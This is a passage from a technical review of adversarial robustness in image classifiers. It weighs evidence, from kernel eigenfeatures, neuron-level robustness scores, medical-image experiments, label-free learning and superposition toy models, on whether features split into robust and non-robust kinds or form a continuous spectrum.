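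This is consistent with Ilyas and colleagues' success with robustified images, because they took the features from an adversarially trained network, whereas these eigenfeatures come from a standard model. The lenient cut-off may also contribute, since a feature can count as robust here even if an adversary overturns it on most images.

Singh and colleagues ran a comparable test on ordinary deep networks. They took the directions in which a network's representation-layer activations vary, scored each by its eigenvalue and its weight in the final classifier, and kept the ten highest-scoring directions for each class. For a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 rose only from 1.02% to 4.35%, while accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 95.28% to 88.53%. For an adversarially trained ResNet-18, accuracy under attack rose from 42.20% to 43.29%.

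The eigenvalues in these networks drop sharply after the tenth. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and late in training the activations for each class tend to gather around a single point, which would produce this drop whether or not the features are robust. The drop therefore may not mark a natural boundary between two kinds of feature. The standard network's 4.35% suggests that the features are mostly not robust. A large eigenvalue in this layer means that natural images differ a lot along a direction, but a deep network can also turn a tiny change to the pixels into a large movement along that direction.

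### What adversarial training does to the kernel

To study adversarial training, Tsilivis and Kempe switched to ordinary convolutional networks, whose kernels change during training. They repeatedly recomputed the kernel from the current weights, using a fixed batch of 250 images for CIFAR-10. Under adversarial training at 8/255, the kernel changed more than under standard training and settled much sooner. The squares of the 20 largest eigenvalues also made up a larger share of the total, so the network relied more on its top features.

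They interpret this as the network both learning new robust features and giving robust features more weight. They infer the greater weight from the fixed kernels, where the top features were the robust ones. They did not score the features of the adversarially trained kernels.

The evidence that the features change is also less direct than it seems. The distance they used is one minus the cosine similarity between two kernel tables, which can grow even if the eigenvectors stay the same. For example, if two eigenvalues go from 1 and 1 to 3 and 1, the distance is already 0.11. They got better evidence by freezing the kernel partway through and continuing adversarial training with only the features available at that point. The earlier they froze it, the larger the gap between ordinary and robust accuracy. So reweighting the features a network starts with doesn't seem to be enough.

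In the earlier experiments that varied the training radius, a gradual shift of weight between two fixed kinds of feature could look like a spectrum of robustness. If adversarial training also changes the features, that explanation is incomplete. But the networks here had only one training radius per dataset, so this experiment does not show whether the features change gradually with the radius.

### Robustness and the geometry of the dataset

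A dataset also limits how robust any feature can be. Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, examined this limit without using labels or a network. They drew a graph with one node per image and linked any two images closer than a distance T. A feature then assigns a number zᵢ to each image. To rule out a constant feature, they required the numbers to average zero and their squares to add up to one, and then minimised

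Σ (zᵢ − zⱼ)², summed over all linked pairs

The best choice is the second eigenvector of the graph's *Laplacian*, a matrix built from its links. Later eigenvectors give further features. The smoothest features have small eigenvalues in the Laplacian, but the corresponding features have large eigenvalues in a kernel, which measures similarity.

If an adversary moves every image by up to ε, the list of feature values moves (apart from a possible change of sign) by at most

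2√2 · √( (λ₂⁺ − λ₂⁻) / (λ₃⁻ − λ₂⁻) )

where λ₂ and λ₃ are the second and third smallest eigenvalues, and the plus and minus signs refer to graphs with thresholds of T + 2ε and T − 2ε. The feature is robust if changing the threshold hardly affects λ₂ and there is a clear gap between λ₂ and λ₃. Garg and colleagues also proved a partial converse. If any robust feature exists for a dataset, their method finds one too, with a loss of robustness that depends on the graph. They consider this result mainly theoretical, because useful guarantees would often require an extremely large dataset.

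The simplest example has two clusters of images, each at most 4ε across, separated by at least 10ε. With T = 6ε, the graph splits into two pieces, and the feature takes one value on each. No perturbation of size ε can change that value. Features that vary within a cluster lack this guarantee, so this dataset has a real division between kinds of feature.

If the images form a chain, each linked only to the next, the eigenvalues are 2 − 2cos(πk/n) for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. For 100 images, they begin 0, 0.0010, 0.0039 and 0.0089. Each feature oscillates slightly faster than the one before, and there is no obvious place to separate smooth features from rough ones. Whether robustness is graded could therefore depend on the dataset, with well-separated clusters tending to produce two kinds of feature and connected images tending to produce a spectrum.

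Garg and colleagues calculated their bound for all 45 pairs of handwritten digits and trained a small network adversarially on each pair. After they removed one outlier, the bound had a modest correlation of 0.52 with the networks' error rates under attack.

### From kernels to ordinary networks

The kernel predicts fragility well for networks that are wide enough and learn slowly enough. Tsilivis and Kempe trained two-layer networks with 1,000 and 10,000 neurons and attacked them with perturbations computed from the kernel, without using the trained weights. These perturbations lowered accuracy about as much as those computed from the trained networks, eventually to 0%.

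Ordinary image classifiers are narrower than the theory assumes, and their weights move much further during training. *When and Why Adversarial Training Improves PINNs (2026)*, which applies the theory to networks that solve physics equations, notes that the theory requires wide layers and weights that move little, and does not fully describe training at finite width. Hou and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to networks whose kernels change during training. According to *Kernels, Data & Physics*, the kernels of practical networks change rapidly at first and then mostly grow in scale, so a kernel computed after a few epochs may describe the final network better than the theoretical one.

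It would be worth repeating the car-and-plane experiment on that kernel, because the published scores describe fixed kernels of fairly simple designs. An eigenfeature also combines comparisons with every training image, and no single neuron has to compute it, so the robustness of a trained network's neurons could be distributed differently even if the robustness of eigenfeatures varies smoothly.

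## Robustness scores of individual features in deep networks

The neurons in a trained network's representation layer are obvious features to score individually, because the final classifier uses only their activations. The shape of the score distribution is a more direct test for a gap between robust and non-robust features than any comparison of whole networks.

### What a distribution of scores could show

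Suppose a representation layer has 512 neurons, each with a robust usefulness between 0 and 0.5 at some fixed radius. If the scores are spread evenly over that range, raising the threshold for "robust" from 0.1 to 0.2 relabels about 102 neurons, and raising it to 0.3 relabels another 102. The choice of threshold is then arbitrary, as it would be if the scores formed one broad hump. But if half the scores cluster around 0.02 and the other half around 0.45, moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.2 relabels almost no neurons, so the two-way split reflects a real division among them.

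An average and a standard deviation are not enough to distinguish two clusters from an even spread. The two clusters and an even spread from −0.14 to 0.61 both have an average of 0.235 and a standard deviation of about 0.215.

The number of humps also depends on the scale. Critical radii spread evenly from 0.01 to 1 on a logarithmic axis pile up near zero on a linear one. Scores that cannot fall below zero, such as those of the kernel eigenfeatures, also pile up there. A gap between two groups is safer evidence than two humps, because it stays empty on any scale that keeps all the features distinct and in the same order.

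Neurons that hardly vary can look like a separate group of robust features. Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, examined the 512 neurons that feed the final classifier of VGG-19 networks trained on CIFAR-10. In the adversarially trained networks, they found that roughly the last hundred neurons in their ranking hardly vary over the dataset. An attack may barely move such a neuron, so it would look very robust despite being useless for classification. A histogram meant to test whether features fall into two groups should therefore include only useful features.

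### Information lost under attack

Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, score a neuron by how much information about the image an adversary can remove from its activation. They use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a neuron g, the vulnerability at radius ε is

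I(X; g(X)) − min I(X′; g(X′))

where X is a random image, X′ is the same image after the adversary has moved it by up to ε, and the minimum is over everything the adversary could do to the dataset.

One of their theoretical cases helps in interpreting the score. It has two equally common classes whose averages lie at +1 and −1 along some direction, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class, and a feature that outputs only the sign of an image's position along that direction. The output is positive for half the images, so the feature carries one bit. If the adversary pushes every image by 1 towards the positive side, the negative class is centred on the boundary, about 75% of images give a positive output, and 0.81 bits remain. A push of 2 leaves 0.09 bits.

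The critical radius of this feature is 1, because an adversary who moves each image that far towards the wrong side makes the feature's sign no better than chance at predicting the label. But its vulnerability at that radius is only 0.19 bits. The vulnerability score rises smoothly through the critical radius, so it doesn't show where the feature stops being robust. The score also doesn't depend on the labels, so a neuron that responds to overall brightness could score well without helping to classify anything.

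Zhu and colleagues applied the score to the 128 neurons in the second convolutional layer of a small network for CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Each of these neurons responds to a patch of 10×10 pixels. They plotted the distribution of vulnerability for standard and adversarially trained networks, averaging over two training runs of each. The two distributions differ visibly even this early in the network, and Zhu and colleagues report that the difference is more distinct in higher layers.

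They compare the two kinds of network but do not consider whether either distribution has one peak or two. The plots could also miss a narrow gap, because the scores come from a heuristic search and a trained estimator, and errors in either would blur the distribution. The difference between the networks fits both the all-or-nothing and the graded account, because adversarial training could have moved neurons from a fragile group to a robust one or made all of them somewhat less fragile.

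Zhu and colleagues included an intermediate training radius only when they scored whole networks. Among standard CIFAR-10 networks and those trained at radii of 2/255 and 8/255, networks with less vulnerable final outputs also tended to lose less accuracy under attack. The relationship was fairly consistent across the three groups, but it does not show how individual neurons changed.

### How far an attack can move a neuron

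The measurements closest to the histogram described above come from Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*. They attacked single neurons in the representation layers of ImageNet networks. For neuron i with activation h, they calculated

sensitivity = (average over images of max |h(x + δ) − h(x)|) / σ

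where the maximum is over perturbations within an ℓ2 radius ε, and σ is the standard deviation of the neuron's activation on unaltered images. They searched hard for the maximum, taking the best of 100 random starts with 250 steps each.

Dividing by σ puts this score on the same scale as usefulness, because Ilyas and colleagues also rescale features to a standard deviation of one. An attack cannot lower a feature's correlation with the label by more than its sensitivity. For example, a neuron with usefulness 0.3 and sensitivity 0.2 has a robust usefulness of at least 0.1. The drop can be smaller than the sensitivity, since the largest change to an activation may be towards the right label.

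In a standard ResNet-50, attacks moved the neurons on average by more than ten times their normal spread. The neurons of a ResNet-50 trained at an ℓ2 radius of 3 moved much less. Usefulness cannot exceed 1, so a sensitivity above 10 should be more than enough to overturn a typical neuron in the standard network. The rebuilt images of Springer and colleagues also suggested that small perturbations can move nearly all of a standard network's neurons. But Guo and colleagues summarise the neurons by a mean and a standard deviation, which could hide a robust minority.

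One study gives separate curves for biological neurons. It used a network fitted to recordings from a monkey's brain to design perturbations for 21 recording sites in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. The sites varied somewhat in sensitivity, but none stood apart as robust. With so few sites, this is weak evidence against a separate group of robust ones. If 10% of all sites were robust, a random sample of 21 would include none of them about one time in nine.

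### Attacks on the whole network, and changes to a neuron's output

Attacking the network once per image and recording how much each neuron's activation changes takes less computation than attacking each neuron separately. Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2019), in *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression*, define a feature's vulnerability as the average absolute change in its activation under such an attack. This average can understate the feature's worst-case vulnerability, because the attack is designed to change the network's final output and may not affect a neuron that another perturbation could easily change.

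Madaan and colleagues plotted histograms of this score for first-layer features on CIFAR-10 and report that adversarial training reduces the distortion of all the features. Training therefore seems to shift the whole distribution more than it removes one fragile group. *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (2019) measures sensitivity layer by layer in three network designs and likewise attributes the benefit of adversarial training to less sensitive neurons.

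However, the score of Madaan and colleagues depends on the scale of the activations. Halving every activation in a layer and doubling the next layer's weights would halve the score and leave the network's predictions unchanged. Their results for whole VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 show that this kind of score can mislead:

| Training | Average vulnerability | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.077 | 13.79% |
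| Standard, with pruning | 0.037 | 14.30% |
| Adversarial | 0.050 | 49.85% |
| Adversarial, Bayesian network | 0.267 | 51.87% |

Pruning, which removes some features entirely, halves the average vulnerability but hardly improves accuracy under attack. The Bayesian network has by far the highest vulnerability but also the best accuracy.

Suri and Evans score each neuron by the smallest change to its output, rather than to the image, that would make the network misclassify. For a neuron feeding the final classifier, this is the margin between the correct class and a rival class, divided by the difference between the neuron's weights for the two. With a margin of 6 and a weight difference of 0.5, the output would have to change by 12.

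The reported distributions are similar for a standard VGG-19 and an adversarially trained one, with most neurons scoring moderate or low. This is the closest any of these studies comes to reporting a single broad hump, though the histograms were smoothed, which can hide a narrow dip between two peaks. More importantly, the score measures how heavily the classifier depends on a neuron, not how much a perturbation of the image can change the neuron's activation, which probably explains why the two distributions look alike. An ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 succeeded on 99.9% of images against the standard network and on 50.7% against the adversarially trained one, so their neurons must differ greatly in something this score does not measure.

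Suri and Evans also removed the most sensitive 20% of neurons. Accuracy fell by 9 points and robustness by 3, which they took as evidence against Ilyas and colleagues' division of features into robust and non-robust. This is not strong evidence, because a neuron that the classifier depends on heavily may still be robust to changes in the image.

### Random noise and worst-case perturbations

Other researchers score features by disturbing the image without an adversary, for example by adding random noise. For linear features, these scores are exactly related to adversarial ones. Independent noise with standard deviation σ on each of n pixel values has a typical length of σ√n. It changes a linear feature with weights a by about σ‖a‖, while an ℓ2 adversary allowed the same length can change it by σ√n·‖a‖. On a 224×224 colour image, the adversary's change is about 388 times as large. Noise with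 standard deviation 0.1 per value moves a linear feature only about as far as an ℓ2 adversary with a radius of 0.1 can.

Linear features have the same robustness ranking under noise and under an ℓ2 adversary, but the ranking can change under an ℓ∞ adversary. For example, a feature with a weight of 1 on one pixel and a feature with weights of 0.1 on a hundred pixels respond equally to noise, but an ℓ∞ adversary can move the second ten times as far. For nonlinear features, the rankings under noise and under an ℓ2 adversary can also differ, because random draws are unlikely to hit the few directions in which a feature changes sharply.

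If noise of a given size destroys a feature's correlation with the label, the feature is fragile at that perturbation size, since an adversary could do at least as much damage. A feature that withstands the noise may still be fragile. Worst-case scores have a milder version of this limitation, since an attack can miss the worst perturbation. A gap in noise scores would not establish a gap in critical radii unless noise scores and worst-case scores were closely related for those features.

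### Complex features respond more to noise

Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, scored 10,000 features of a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The features are directions in the representation layer, which has about a fifth as many neurons. The researchers found these directions by approximating the layer's activations as sums of non-negative parts, with ten parts for each class. They used directions instead of neurons because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

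For 2,000 validation images, the researchers drew 100 samples of Gaussian noise at each of three standard deviations, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, and measured the variance of each feature's response. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this noise would move a linear feature about as far as ℓ2 adversaries with radii equal to those standard deviations, which fall within the range that matters most in the transfer experiments.

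They compared this variance with each feature's *complexity*, which is low if a linear readout can already recover the feature from early layers and high if it appears only near the end. Detectors of grass and sky are simple, while detectors of whiskers and insect legs are among the most complex. More complex features tended to be less robust. This fits Springer and colleagues' idea that standard networks use fragile features such as the texture of whiskers, although noise is a much weaker test than an attack.

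Fel and colleagues report that more complex features tend to be less robust, but they do not discuss whether the robustness scores have a gap. Although they describe complexity as a spectrum, the trend alone does not prove that robustness is one too. The same overall trend would appear if simple features formed one robust cluster and complex features formed one fragile cluster.

### Noise and fog at different depths

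*Suppress and Diversify* contains the kind of plot that could settle the matter, but for ordinary image corruptions. For each feature z in a pretrained ResNet-18, it gives the change in the feature relative to the change in the image:

‖z(x) − z(h(x))‖ / ‖x − h(x)‖

where h adds noise, fog or some other corruption. A feature counts as γ-robust if this ratio is below γ. The paper plots the cumulative distribution, which is the share of features that qualify as γ rises.

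In such a plot, a gap between two groups would appear as a flat stretch in a rising curve. The paper analyzes how the curves shift with depth but does not test for flat stretches. At a given γ, the share of robust features falls steadily from early to late layers under noise, fog and 13 other corruptions.

Because the scores shift with depth, a histogram should not combine neurons from different layers. If each layer's scores had one peak in a different place, the combined histogram could have several peaks, none of which would correspond to a kind of feature.

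The paper's definition also scores a feature on one image at a time, so a distribution of these scores mixes differences between neurons with differences between images. If each neuron's response varied enough between images, two distinct groups of neurons could appear as one smooth curve. Averaging over images before plotting would remove this problem, and the paper does average over images when it ranks neurons for its next experiment.

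### Thresholds on continuous scores

In that experiment, *Suppress and Diversify* ranks the neurons in the network's first stage by their average score and splits the ranking in half. It keeps one half active, sets the other to zero and fits a new linear classifier. Networks that kept the more robust half lost less accuracy under all 15 image corruptions. This shows that the score predicts something useful about the network. But splitting at the median always produces two groups of equal size, and their average scores will differ even if the scores are evenly spread.

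Kim, Lee and Ro (2022), in *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, measure how much noise variance each unit of a late layer can tolerate while the network still predicts the label. They call a unit robust if this tolerance exceeds the largest natural variance of any unit, and non-robust otherwise. In an adversarially trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 99.38% using only the robust units and 20.64% using only the non-robust ones.

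With the robust units alone, the network labelled 99.87% of *unaltered* images correctly, compared with only 79.73% for the original network. This is probably because Kim and colleagues use the image's correct label when fitting the noise levels, so the choice of units carries information about the answer. The large difference between the groups is therefore only weak evidence that there are two kinds of feature, whose tolerances were separated by a gap before the threshold divided them.

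Ranking features and keeping the top few is another way to impose a threshold. Singh and colleagues propose a defence that keeps the highest-scoring directions in the representation layer. They score a direction u for class c by λ(β·u)², where λ is the variance along u and β holds the classifier's weights for that class. They derive this score from a lower bound on robust usefulness, but the bound's term for the adversary's damage is the same whichever directions one keeps, so it does not affect the ranking. By their own calculation, the score is also the direction's contribution to usefulness on unaltered images, so it cannot distinguish a useful robust direction from an equally useful fragile one.

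The best number of directions to keep also varies. For adversarially trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, Singh and colleagues got the best results with ten per class, which matches the drop in the eigenvalues. For a larger network on the same dataset, accuracy under attack was slightly higher with 20 than with ten (61.02% against 60.72%). On CIFAR-100, it was higher with 115 than with 100 (31.91% against 31.29%). The differences are small, but they don't suggest that accuracy depends on a fixed cutoff.

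### The missing histogram

Nobody seems to have published a histogram of worst-case robust usefulness for all the neurons in a representation layer at several radii. Springer and colleagues define robustness for exactly these neurons, but test it indirectly through rebuilt images. The other studies each lack something that the histogram would need:

| Study | Disturbance | Layer | Main limitation for testing a gap |
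|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Worst case for the neuron | Second convolutional layer | Ignores labels; early layer |
| Guo and colleagues | Worst case for the neuron | Representation layer | Only a mean and standard deviation |
| Madaan and colleagues | Attack on the whole network | First layer | Depends on the scale of activations |
| Suri and Evans | Change to the neuron's output | Representation layer | No perturbation of the image |
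| Fel and colleagues | Random noise | Representation layer | Trend with complexity only |
| *Suppress and Diversify* | Noise, fog and other corruptions | Several layers | No adversary; ignores labels |

The experiment would be feasible. Attacking 512 neurons on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, at five radii and with 50 steps per attack, takes 128 million gradient calculations, equivalent to about 2,560 passes through the training set or a few runs of adversarial training.

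With ten classes, the researcher would also have to choose which label each neuron predicts, for example by pairing it with the class it best separates from the rest. The attack would then lower the neuron's activation on images of that class and raise it on all others. Repeating this at several radii would give a curve of robustness against radius for each neuron and an estimate of its critical radius.

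The result would still depend on the choice of basis, as it does for linear features, so it would be worth scoring the directions from Fel and colleagues in the same way. A gap in the scores for both the neurons and these directions would be much better evidence for two kinds of feature than a gap for only one of them.

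## Evidence that favours two distinct kinds of feature

Without a histogram of critical radii, the case for two kinds of feature has to be indirect. It would be stronger if the boundary between robust and non-robust features stayed the same when researchers changed the radius. A difference between the two groups in a property not used to define them would also help, such as how well they work on blurred images or whether a network can learn them without labels.

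### Biomedical images

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* looks for both signs in five datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images that includes tissue slides, chest X-rays, retinal scans, CT slices and breast ultrasound. For each dataset, the researchers used the random-label method of Ilyas and colleagues with an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. They perturbed only the training images that a standard network classified correctly, trained a new network on the perturbed images and tested it on the original test set.

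The new networks scored well above chance on all five datasets. They reached 59.24% on the tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on the chest X-rays, where it gives 50%. These scores are averaged over classes, so a common class cannot inflate them. Some of this accuracy could come from robust feature leakage, because the study had no dataset like the fixed-rule one, which controls for it.

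The researchers also trained networks adversarially at 4/255 and tested everything on MedMNIST-C, which alters the test pictures with noise, blur, compression and changes of contrast:

| Dataset and training | Original pictures | Altered pictures | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, standard | 88.55% | 24.89% | 0% |
| Tissue slides, adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% | 57.45% |
| Retinal scans, standard | 82.90% | 27.72% | 0% |
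| Retinal scans, adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% | 59.00% |

On most datasets, the accuracy of networks that had learned only from perturbations fell to barely above chance on the altered pictures. This is the study's best evidence for a difference in kind, because nobody used blur or compression to decide which features were non-robust.

But graded fragility predicts the same result. If critical radii form a continuous range, noise and blur will tend to destroy the most fragile features first, and the accuracy of a network that has only those features will fall most. This comparison covers only the two ends of the range, so it cannot show whether any features lie between them. The chest X-rays are also an exception, because the network trained on perturbations alone still did well on altered pictures and the adversarially trained network was not the best. Fragility under attack and fragility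 under ordinary corruption therefore don't always occur together.

### Doubling the radius

The researchers then repeated the experiments at 8/255 and found the same overall trends. The adversarially trained networks became slightly less accurate on unaltered pictures. The networks trained on perturbations gained a little accuracy on some datasets and lost more on others, but stayed well above chance.

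A gap would produce this stability. If no feature had a critical radius between 4/255 and 8/255, both radii would sort the features identically.

A spectrum of robustness would produce the same results. Suppose critical radii are spread evenly on a logarithmic axis from 0.125/255 to 128/255, a range of ten doublings. A cut at 4/255 then makes half of the features non-robust, and a cut at 8/255 makes 60% non-robust. Plenty of useful features lie on each side of both cuts, so a new network will still learn something from perturbations, and adversarial training will still reduce accuracy. Moving the cut from 4/255 to 8/255 is only one doubling, while the training radii that Springer and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 span eight.

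Accuracy is also a poor measure of how many features a perturbation overturns. A perturbation of 8/255 could overturn many features that survive 4/255, but these would not improve the new network's accuracy if they repeated what it had already learned. A better test would use many radii and look for a plateau with a change on either side.

At least one related measure does change over a wider range. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assume that a network's representation divides into a robust part and a non-robust part, and they sort the 50,000 ImageNet validation images by which networks classify them correctly. A standard ResNet-50 is right and an adversarially trained one is wrong on 3,803 images when the training radius is 0.5, on 5,002 when it is 1, and on 8,463 when it is 3. The reverse happens on 2,317, 2,140 and 1,807 images, which they interpret as cases where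 fragile cues mislead the standard network. Neither count levels off, which is some evidence against a natural boundary between 0.5 and 3. But these are counts for whole networks, so a gradual shift in how the networks weight their features could also explain them.

### Learning without labels

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) present a more ambitious test in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. If someone sabotages training data by stamping a meaningless mark on every picture of a frog, a classifier will learn to use the mark, which will be "useful" even though it has nothing to do with frogs. They argue that a real feature should also be useful under other ways of learning.

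Li and colleagues compared ordinary supervised learning with three methods that use no labels: contrastive learning, masked image modelling and diffusion models. Contrastive learning trains a network to respond alike to two altered copies of the same picture and differently to other pictures. Masked image modelling trains a network to fill in hidden patches of a picture. After training, they froze each network and fitted a linear classifier to its activations.

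Their training pictures came from the rebuilding procedure of Ilyas and colleagues. To make the robust pictures, they matched the activations of an adversarially trained network and set no limit on the change. To make the non-robust ones, they matched a standard network's activations with a change of at most 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. The table gives accuracy on real test images as a percentage of what the same method achieves when it learns from the original pictures:

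| Training pictures | Masked modelling | Contrastive | Diffusion | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust | 89.6 | 79.1 | 83.1 | 88.0 |
| CIFAR-10, non-robust | 30.7 | 43.3 | 51.2 | 91.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, robust | 69.1 | 77.5 | 86.1 | 88.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust | 13.4 | 7.4 | 14.1 | 64.5 |

On CIFAR-10, supervised learning learns slightly more from the non-robust images than from the robust ones, while every other method tested learns far less from them. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one learning method. If they are right, this is the kind of independent difference that two distinct kinds of feature should show.

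The experiment's design makes this result less surprising. A non-robust picture is an ordinary photograph, such as one of a truck, with a tiny change and the label "frog". Training without the label strongly encourages a network to represent the truck but gives almost no encouragement to represent the change. Li and colleagues then fit the linear classifier on the same pictures, so it has to predict "frog" from activations that mostly describe trucks. The robust pictures don't have this problem, because an unlimited change can make a frog visible.

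In the earlier example of linear features, the wide, medium and narrow directions account for about 94%, 6% and 0.2% of the variation among images. A network that learns by filling in or restoring pictures therefore gains a lot from the wide direction, a little from the medium one and almost nothing from the narrow one. Its usefulness scores would fall steeply from wide to narrow even if a thousand other directions had widths in between. The test of Li and colleagues may therefore be measuring how much each feature varies, which for linear features is one of the two factors in the critical radius. Rebuilding the pictures from networks trained at many radii, as Springer and colleagues did for test images, would show whether the scores drop suddenly or gradually.

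Another experiment by Li and colleagues avoids this weakness. They made perturbations with the three label-free methods, then trained supervised networks on them. A supervised network sees the labels, so training rewards it for learning even a faint signal. Starting from random noise, perturbations made with a contrastive network gave 60.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when another contrastive network learned from them, but only 18.7% under supervised learning. With diffusion models the figures were 31.1% and 14.1%. This is fairly good evidence that some fragile features are specific to one method of learning. However, the experiment only separates fragile features from each other and has no robust pictures for comparison. The separation is also incomplete, since contrastive learning did almost as well as masked modelling on perturbations made for masked modelling (21.7% against 22.2%).

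Attacks show a similar pattern. Li and colleagues perturbed images to disrupt the contrastive objective and measured the effect on classification accuracy. Accuracy fell from 78.5% to 70.3% with the full objective, to 59.8% after they removed two of its components, and to 33.2% with a still simpler objective. When they attacked classification directly in a supervised network, accuracy was 0.8%. Li and colleagues comment that the distinction between learning methods "is not absolute".

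### Are the robust features robust?

Li and colleagues also question whether robust features are enough to make a network robust. They trained networks on the robust CIFAR-10 pictures and attacked them with AutoAttack, a demanding combination of attacks. Networks trained without labels had accuracies below 3% at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. For supervised learning at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the first version of their paper reported 3.65%, but a later revision corrected this to 18.93%. The corrected figure is close to the 21.9% that Ilyas and colleagues had reported with a weaker attack, so their supervised result largely stands. Li and colleagues now say that robust features alone *might* be insufficient for robustness across learning methods.

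Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) offer a reply in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They trained a ResNet-50 in the standard way on robust CIFAR-10 pictures. Its accuracy under attack was 42.2% at an ℓ∞ radius of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. When they rebuilt pictures from the network's activations, the results mostly looked like the images the reconstruction started from, as they do for a standard network. The network had apparently learned to rely on fragile features. Crawford and colleagues explain this by the entanglement that Springer and colleagues proposed, in which pictures that contain robust features also contain fragile ones, so standard training can use either.

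This argument defends the idea that features matter, but it is an odd defence of a split into two kinds, because it depends on nobody being able to give a network the robust features without the fragile ones.

Later work has mostly accepted the finding about usefulness. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) interprets this finding as a sign that non-robust features may not transfer between learning methods as robust ones do. Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification*, studied small networks trained to recognise a single class. These networks learned fragile features, such as texture, that did not always help, so usefulness evidently depends on the task as well as on the feature.

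### More features than dimensions

The clearest result in favour of two kinds of feature comes from synthetic data, where the true list of features is known, unlike in real images. It involves superposition, the overlap that results when a network represents more features than it has neurons.

The standard example has 100 input features and 20 neurons. The network compresses an input x and then tries to rebuild it:

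h = Wx,  x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. At most 20 directions can be perpendicular to one another, so a network that represents all 100 features must let some directions overlap. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. This does little harm if most features are zero at any given time, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero and a negative bias b suppresses small false signals.

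An adversary can change the signal for one feature by nudging all the features that overlap with it. Suppose all 100 directions have length one and are spread as evenly as 20 dimensions allow. A perturbation of length ε can then move the signal for any one feature, before the bias and the ReLU, by √(100/20) · ε, or about 2.2ε. If the directions were perpendicular, it could move the signal by only ε.

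*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* uses this network to test which features adversarial training discards. It randomly assigns 30 features to the robust class and multiplies their values by 6.0, then multiplies the values of the other 70 by 0.2. The idea that robust features are strong, while non-robust ones are weaker but more numerous, comes from *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024), a theoretical analysis. That paper likens robust features to a cat's ears, which fill only a few patches of a picture, and treats the fine texture in most other patches as noise-like.

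At all four sparsity levels tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. At the two highest levels, the standard network kept all 100 features.

### What evenly spread amplitudes would give

The experiment shows that adversarial training can find a division that already exists in the data. It cannot show that real data have one, because the experimenter chose the factor of thirty between the two amplitudes. The experimenter also chose the adversary's radius, which was a tenth of the average length of the input. For these data that is roughly 0.9 to 1.4, several times larger than any non-robust value and several times smaller than any active robust one.

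A simplified calculation suggests what would happen without a gap. Give each feature its own neuron, so that nothing overlaps, and let the network rebuild a feature of value a as w times its input. The adversary can lower the input by ε. Training on an equal mix of unaltered and perturbed inputs, as in the paper, then minimises

½(a − wa)² + ½(a − w(a − ε))²

for w between 0 and 1. The best w is 1 if a is at least ε. It shrinks as a falls below ε and reaches 0 when a is ε/2. The network keeps strong features whole, weakens those in a narrow band and drops everything below the band.

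For the paper's data, every radius from 0.4 to more than 4 would drop exactly the 70 weak features, which agrees with what the paper found. Now spread 100 amplitudes evenly from 0.2 to 6. A radius of 1 would drop about 5 features, a radius of 2 about 14 and a radius of 4 about 31. At each radius the network still sorts its features quite sharply into kept and dropped, but the boundary goes wherever the adversary's radius puts it. The sharp sorting is therefore no evidence of two kinds. What would count is the plateau, the range of radii over which the number of dropped features stays at 70. (Overlap between features would change the exact numbers.)

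The paper's first experiment supports the same point. All 100 features have the same range of values and the same chance of being active, so they are all of one kind, yet adversarial training still drops more of them than standard training does at every sparsity level tested. The paper attributes this to distinct classes of feature, which these data do not contain. A more likely explanation is that the features compete for limited space. The surviving features tend to lie in opposite pairs, which interfere little because the ReLU removes negative signals, and 20 dimensions have room for only 40 features arranged that way.

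### Superposition as a rival explanation

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) first reported that vulnerability rises with the number of features per dimension, but was tentative about how far this explains adversarial examples in practice. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition could be their main cause. They trained 30 of the small networks described above at different sparsities, with all features equally important, and found that networks with more superposition were more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and features overlapped about twice as much on average in the standard networks as in the robust ones.

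They also looked for the mechanism in ResNet-18. If an attack works by slightly changing many overlapping features, it should make more features active than usual. In the network's last stage, a strong attack raised the average number of active features, measured with a sparse autoencoder, from 126 to 351. A weaker single-step attack hardly changed the number there.

Stevinson and colleagues tested the mechanism in a small linear network whose inputs all count equally as evidence for their classes. They calculated the best perturbation from the directions of the features alone, and the perturbations that attacks produced closely matched it, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. Attacks also transferred more often between networks that arranged their features more similarly, with success rates rising from 5% to 98%.

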